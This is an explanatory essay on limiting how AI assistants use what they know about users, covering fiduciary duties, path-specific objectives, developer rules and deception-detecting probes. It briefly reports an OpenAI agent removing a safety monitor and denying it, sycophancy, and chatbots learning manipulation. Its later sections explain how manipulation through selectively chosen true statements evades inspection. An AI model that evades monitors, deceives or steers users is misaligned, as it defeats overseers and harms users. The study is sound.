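People already handle dangerous personal knowledge by limiting its use. Therapists need to know what their patients are afraid of, so the American Psychological Association's ethics code limits what psychologists may do with people's trust. It forbids them to exploit people over whom they have authority, such as patients and students. They also may not ask current patients for testimonials, or solicit business in person from people whose circumstances make them vulnerable to undue influence. Psychologists still know what their patients told them once therapy is over, so they may not have a sexual relationship with a former patient for at least two years afterwards, and even then they must be able to show that they are not exploiting the patient.

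A *fiduciary* is someone who must act in another person's interests, such as a lawyer or a trustee. Under the traditional rule, if a trustee buys the trust's property for himself, a court can cancel the sale even if he paid a fair price. Because the rule forbids the conflict of interest itself, which is easy to see, the court doesn't have to work out what he was thinking or whether he abused his knowledge, which is hard to prove.

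In 2016 the American law professor Jack Balkin argued that online companies should count as *information fiduciaries* if they gather personal data and invite their users' trust. They could still make money from the data, but not by betraying the people it came from. For example, a map service should not take money from a restaurant to label a route past it as the best one. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business built on targeted advertising can hardly be loyal to the people it targets.

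Balkin's idea suits Ana's assistant, at least if she pays for it and its maker gets no commission from bookmakers, but it doesn't suit the bookmaker, because gamblers don't expect a bookmaker to look after their interests. Professional duties also depend partly on the professional having something to lose. A therapist who exploits a patient may lose her licence. An AI has no licence or career, so its developer has to face the penalties instead.

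### Removing the reward for manipulation

Engineers can try to build something like the trustee's rule into an AI's training, so that it gains nothing by changing a person's mind. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A user's political opinions are an example. Designers would struggle to score every opinion a user might hold, and it might be wrong of them to try. The paper instead proposes giving the AI no incentive to influence those opinions.

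They analyse the problem with a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means the first affects the second. For a news app, one arrow runs from the app's choice of articles to the user's opinions, and another from those opinions to the user's clicks, which are the app's reward. A separate route runs from the choice of articles to the clicks through things that aren't delicate, such as how often the user opens the app. An AI can have an incentive to control anything on a route from its action to its reward, so an ordinary news app can have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

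The method removes this incentive as follows:

1. The designers draw the diagram and decide which parts of it are delicate.
2. They choose a default way for the AI to act, such as picking articles at random, and estimate how the delicate part would develop if the AI acted that way.
3. For each action the AI could take, they calculate the reward it would get if the action had its usual effects on everything else but the delicate part developed as it would have by default.
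4. They train the AI to maximise this calculated reward.

In the diagram, this deletes the arrows through which the AI's action affects the delicate part. Ordinary training maximises the average of *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)), where *U* is the total reward, *a* is the action and *Z* is the delicate part. The new method replaces *Z*(*a*) with *Z*(*d*), where *d* is the default.

Suppose an app shows a reader one article a day for two days. He clicks on 60% of gardening articles and 40% of conspiracy articles, but after being shown one conspiracy article, he would click on 90% of them the next day. Two gardening articles get an average of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 clicks and two conspiracy articles get 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so ordinary training favours conspiracies. If the calculation instead assumes that his interests don't change, two conspiracy articles get only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the app shows him gardening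 articles.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, where people became more interested in whatever they saw. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues think political opinions may be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides. But an app with no incentive to radicalise a user may still do so if the articles he finds most interesting happen to be radicalising.

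The designers also have to know a great deal in advance. They need the right diagram, but it is often unclear how to divide a real person's mind into parts. They have to observe at least some of the delicate part, which is hard when it is a belief. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments alone generally can't show what would have happened by default, so the designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also have to make a moral choice about what counts as delicate.

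So the method doesn't reduce what anyone knows about people. In its most principled version, it needs a good model of how a user's opinions would develop. (A cruder version records the opinions at the start and treats them as fixed.)

Another of their examples shows a gap that matters for Ana. An AI is meant to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and earns a reward of 10. An AI trained to treat the person's position as delicate takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, because the AI adapts to events without causing them.

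If a betting app's designers treat Ana's mood as delicate, the app has no incentive to make her lonely, but it can still profit by sending her a free bet when she is. To prevent that, the designers would have to treat her decision whether to bet as delicate. This would remove the app's incentive to talk her into a bet, but it would also remove an assistant's incentive to talk her out of one if the assistant were trained the same way. Someone has to decide that the assistant may influence this decision and the betting app may not, because the diagram doesn't determine it.

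### Developers' rules

AI developers also write limits on use in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Businesses that build products on Claude can't override some of the document's rules, including one that Claude should never "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. A betting company could restrict its Claude product to talking about football, but it couldn't tell Claude to use Ana's loneliness against her.

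Anthropic accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. None of these rules limits what Claude may know. Anthropic even wants Claude to notice when a user asking for help with code seems worried about losing their job.

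OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI's models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. The Spec limits how they act on that understanding. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reconsider an angry email before sending it, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made.

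thezvi also reports that the revision left OpenAI's "red line" principles unchanged. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), these include a commitment not to allow the use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples. In one, ChatGPT knows that a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. It should use that fact to choose the evening's plans, ramen and mini-golf, but not mention his sobriety in the birthday invitation it writes. In another, a user who asked for help to stop ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate dessert. ChatGPT should check once and place the order if the user confirms the exception. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that. Under the check-once rule, Ana could get back onto the betting site at midnight after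 a single question.

Models don't always follow these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, despite OpenAI's own rules against sycophancy.

Developers can measure and reduce such failures. OpenAI tests for *emotional reliance*, an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, the company changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour.

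Such tests examine what a model writes, which is enough to catch a chatbot that begs its users not to leave. But sometimes an honest reply and a manipulative one contain the same words. An assistant may praise Ben's opening to keep him reading until the criticism, or to get him to renew his subscription. If a rule depends on a reply's purpose, the developer may have to look inside the model to enforce it.

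### Garrabrant and Shah on inspection

Scott Garrabrant thinks that looking inside will not be enough. He discussed the question with Rohin Shah in February 2021, two years after he and Kumar argued that modelling people is close to manipulating them "in design space".

One commenter on that original argument said it sounded like "magical thinking". The commenter imagined Taylor, a police data scientist who wants to fit a simple statistical model that predicts which crimes detectives will solve, so that they don't waste time on the others. The commenter asked whether Taylor should give up the project because the model is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime. The commenter also argued that any AI operating in the real world will probably learn about people, so we have to solve the resulting problems anyway.

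The example is a good reply to the claim that similar designs tend to turn into each other, because Taylor's model only produces a list and will never rob a bank. The example is less reassuring about an AI that makes plans and acts on them. It also fits the view that limits belong on use, because the list would help burglars as much as detectives, and the police can control who sees it.

By 2021 Garrabrant meant something different by "close." He still thought a system that models people could easily become one that manipulates them, but his main point was now that overseers would find it hard to tell the two apart. He thought that with 20 years of effort, inspectors might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that is thinking about people in order to manipulate them from one that is doing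 so for legitimate reasons.

The main objection to limits on use is that, on Garrabrant's view, inspectors can't see whether an AI is using its knowledge of people badly. They might be able to see whether it is thinking about people at all, so a rule against that might be easier to check. Garrabrant thought there was a small but not negligible chance that AI without human models would be enough to secure a good future, and that the idea deserved more research.

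Shah agreed that an AI is harder to oversee when its work is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about oversight. The methods he had in mind included training the AI on cases designed to make it fail, looking for signs of deception in its internal concepts, and examining what it would have done in other situations.

He also argued that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task. An AI that does physics needs to know little about people even if people train it, while an AI that sells things needs to know a lot however its developers train it. His example of useful science with little human modelling was AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes.

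Shah conceded that people give an AI more information about themselves when they judge its reasoning as well as whether its answers are right. He suggested that this might multiply the information about people by ten for a physics AI (a number he said he had made up), while for a marketing AI it might add 1%. Checking an AI's reasoning is one of the best ways to enforce a limit on use, but it also teaches the AI about the people who check it. An AI that learns nothing about people has to do without much of that checking.

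Shah thought a physics AI somewhat more capable than people would probably be safer than one that models people, because it would not know how to deceive anyone. But Shah also worried that a vastly more capable one might seek more resources, quickly learn about people to get those resources, and then turn on people. Garrabrant agreed that people should not rely on AI without human models forever.

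Shah and Garrabrant differ less in their practical advice than in their arguments. Shah would also prefer developers to push AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But this is no use to Ana, Ben or Carla, because they each want help with a task about a person. Under Garrabrant's safer boundary, they couldn't use the assistant at all.

### Inspecting a model's picture of its user

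Inspectors can now see some of what a model represents about people. Chen and colleagues used classifiers to predict users' traits from a chatbot's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different kind of user, such as a richer one, the chatbot's answers changed to suit that user. This is better evidence that the chatbot models its users than the classifiers' accuracy is, because it shows that the patterns the classifiers detected affect what the chatbot does. It isn't conclusive, since the change might only have pushed the chatbot towards topics that richer people write about.

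Anthropic's study of emotion patterns in Claude likewise shows that researchers can find some signs of what a model has registered. But these signs aren't enough to make the distinction that Garrabrant thought impossible. Ana's assistant and a bookmaker's chatbot would both register that she is lonely, so an inspector who finds "lonely" inside a model can't tell from that which of the two it is.

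Work on deception comes closer. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal activity to tell the model's honest replies from its deceptive ones. When set to wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary replies, the classifier caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive ones in their tests. They called the method promising but not yet a robust defence.

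One reason for their caution is the number of false alarms. If 100 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, such a classifier catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in ten is correct. The flags may still be useful, because people can review about 1,100 replies more easily than 100,000.

These results suggest that Garrabrant was too pessimistic about lies, at least in present models. Manipulation with true statements is harder to detect, because the model doesn't have to write anything that conflicts with what it has learned. An inspector would have to find out why the model chose one true sentence over another. Some models may also interfere with the inspection. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

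As under the trustee's rule, inspectors can also look for conflicts of interest. They can ask who pays for an assistant and what its training rewarded, without reading its thoughts. If the developer trained it to maximise bets or time spent in the app, inspectors have good reason to expect manipulation. This would not catch everything, since the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study learned to manipulate people from a reward as innocent as a thumbs up. But an inspector who knew about that reward would at least know where to look for manipulation.

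### Ana, Ben and Carla under limits on use

| Person | Permitted use | Forbidden use | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Suggest that she ring her sister on a lonely night | Send her a free bet on a lonely night | Who profits if she bets, and when the offers go out |
| Ben | Start with a strength, then explain the problem on page two | Start with a strength and leave out the problem | Whether a less sensitive student gets the same list of problems |
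| Carla | Compare prices and suggest that she decide tomorrow | Show her the most expensive coffin while she is crying | Whether the order of the coffins changes when a customer is upset |

Ana's case suits a limit on use very well, because the assistant can keep the fact that makes its help possible. The weakness is that a new owner may not keep the limit. If a betting company buys the firm that makes the assistant, it may also get a year of records about Ana's lonely nights. Thieves could take the same records. Records the assistant doesn't hold can't be sold or stolen, so even someone who relies mainly on limits on use has a reason to delete what the assistant no longer needs.

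In Ben's case, an inspector doesn't need access to the model's thoughts. She submits the same draft twice, once as Ben and once as a student who enjoys harsh criticism. The order and tone of the comments may differ, but the assistant should tell both students about page two. If it tells only the tougher student, it is using what it knows about Ben to keep the truth from him. An assistant with a bad motive could still pass this test, but Ben would get the comments he asked for.

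The same test is easy to apply to Carla's seller if he uses software to arrange the coffins. Her assistant is harder to judge. Under OpenAI's rule, it may help her reflect but may not decide for her, so if she still wants the $6,000 coffin the next day, the assistant should order it. But the assistant also chooses what she reflects on. It could mention the price of the coffin, her rent and the cost of a headstone, or the hymn and how many people are coming. Everything in both lists might be true, so an assistant that had decided, without telling her, that she should spend less could steer her that way by mentioning only the first list.
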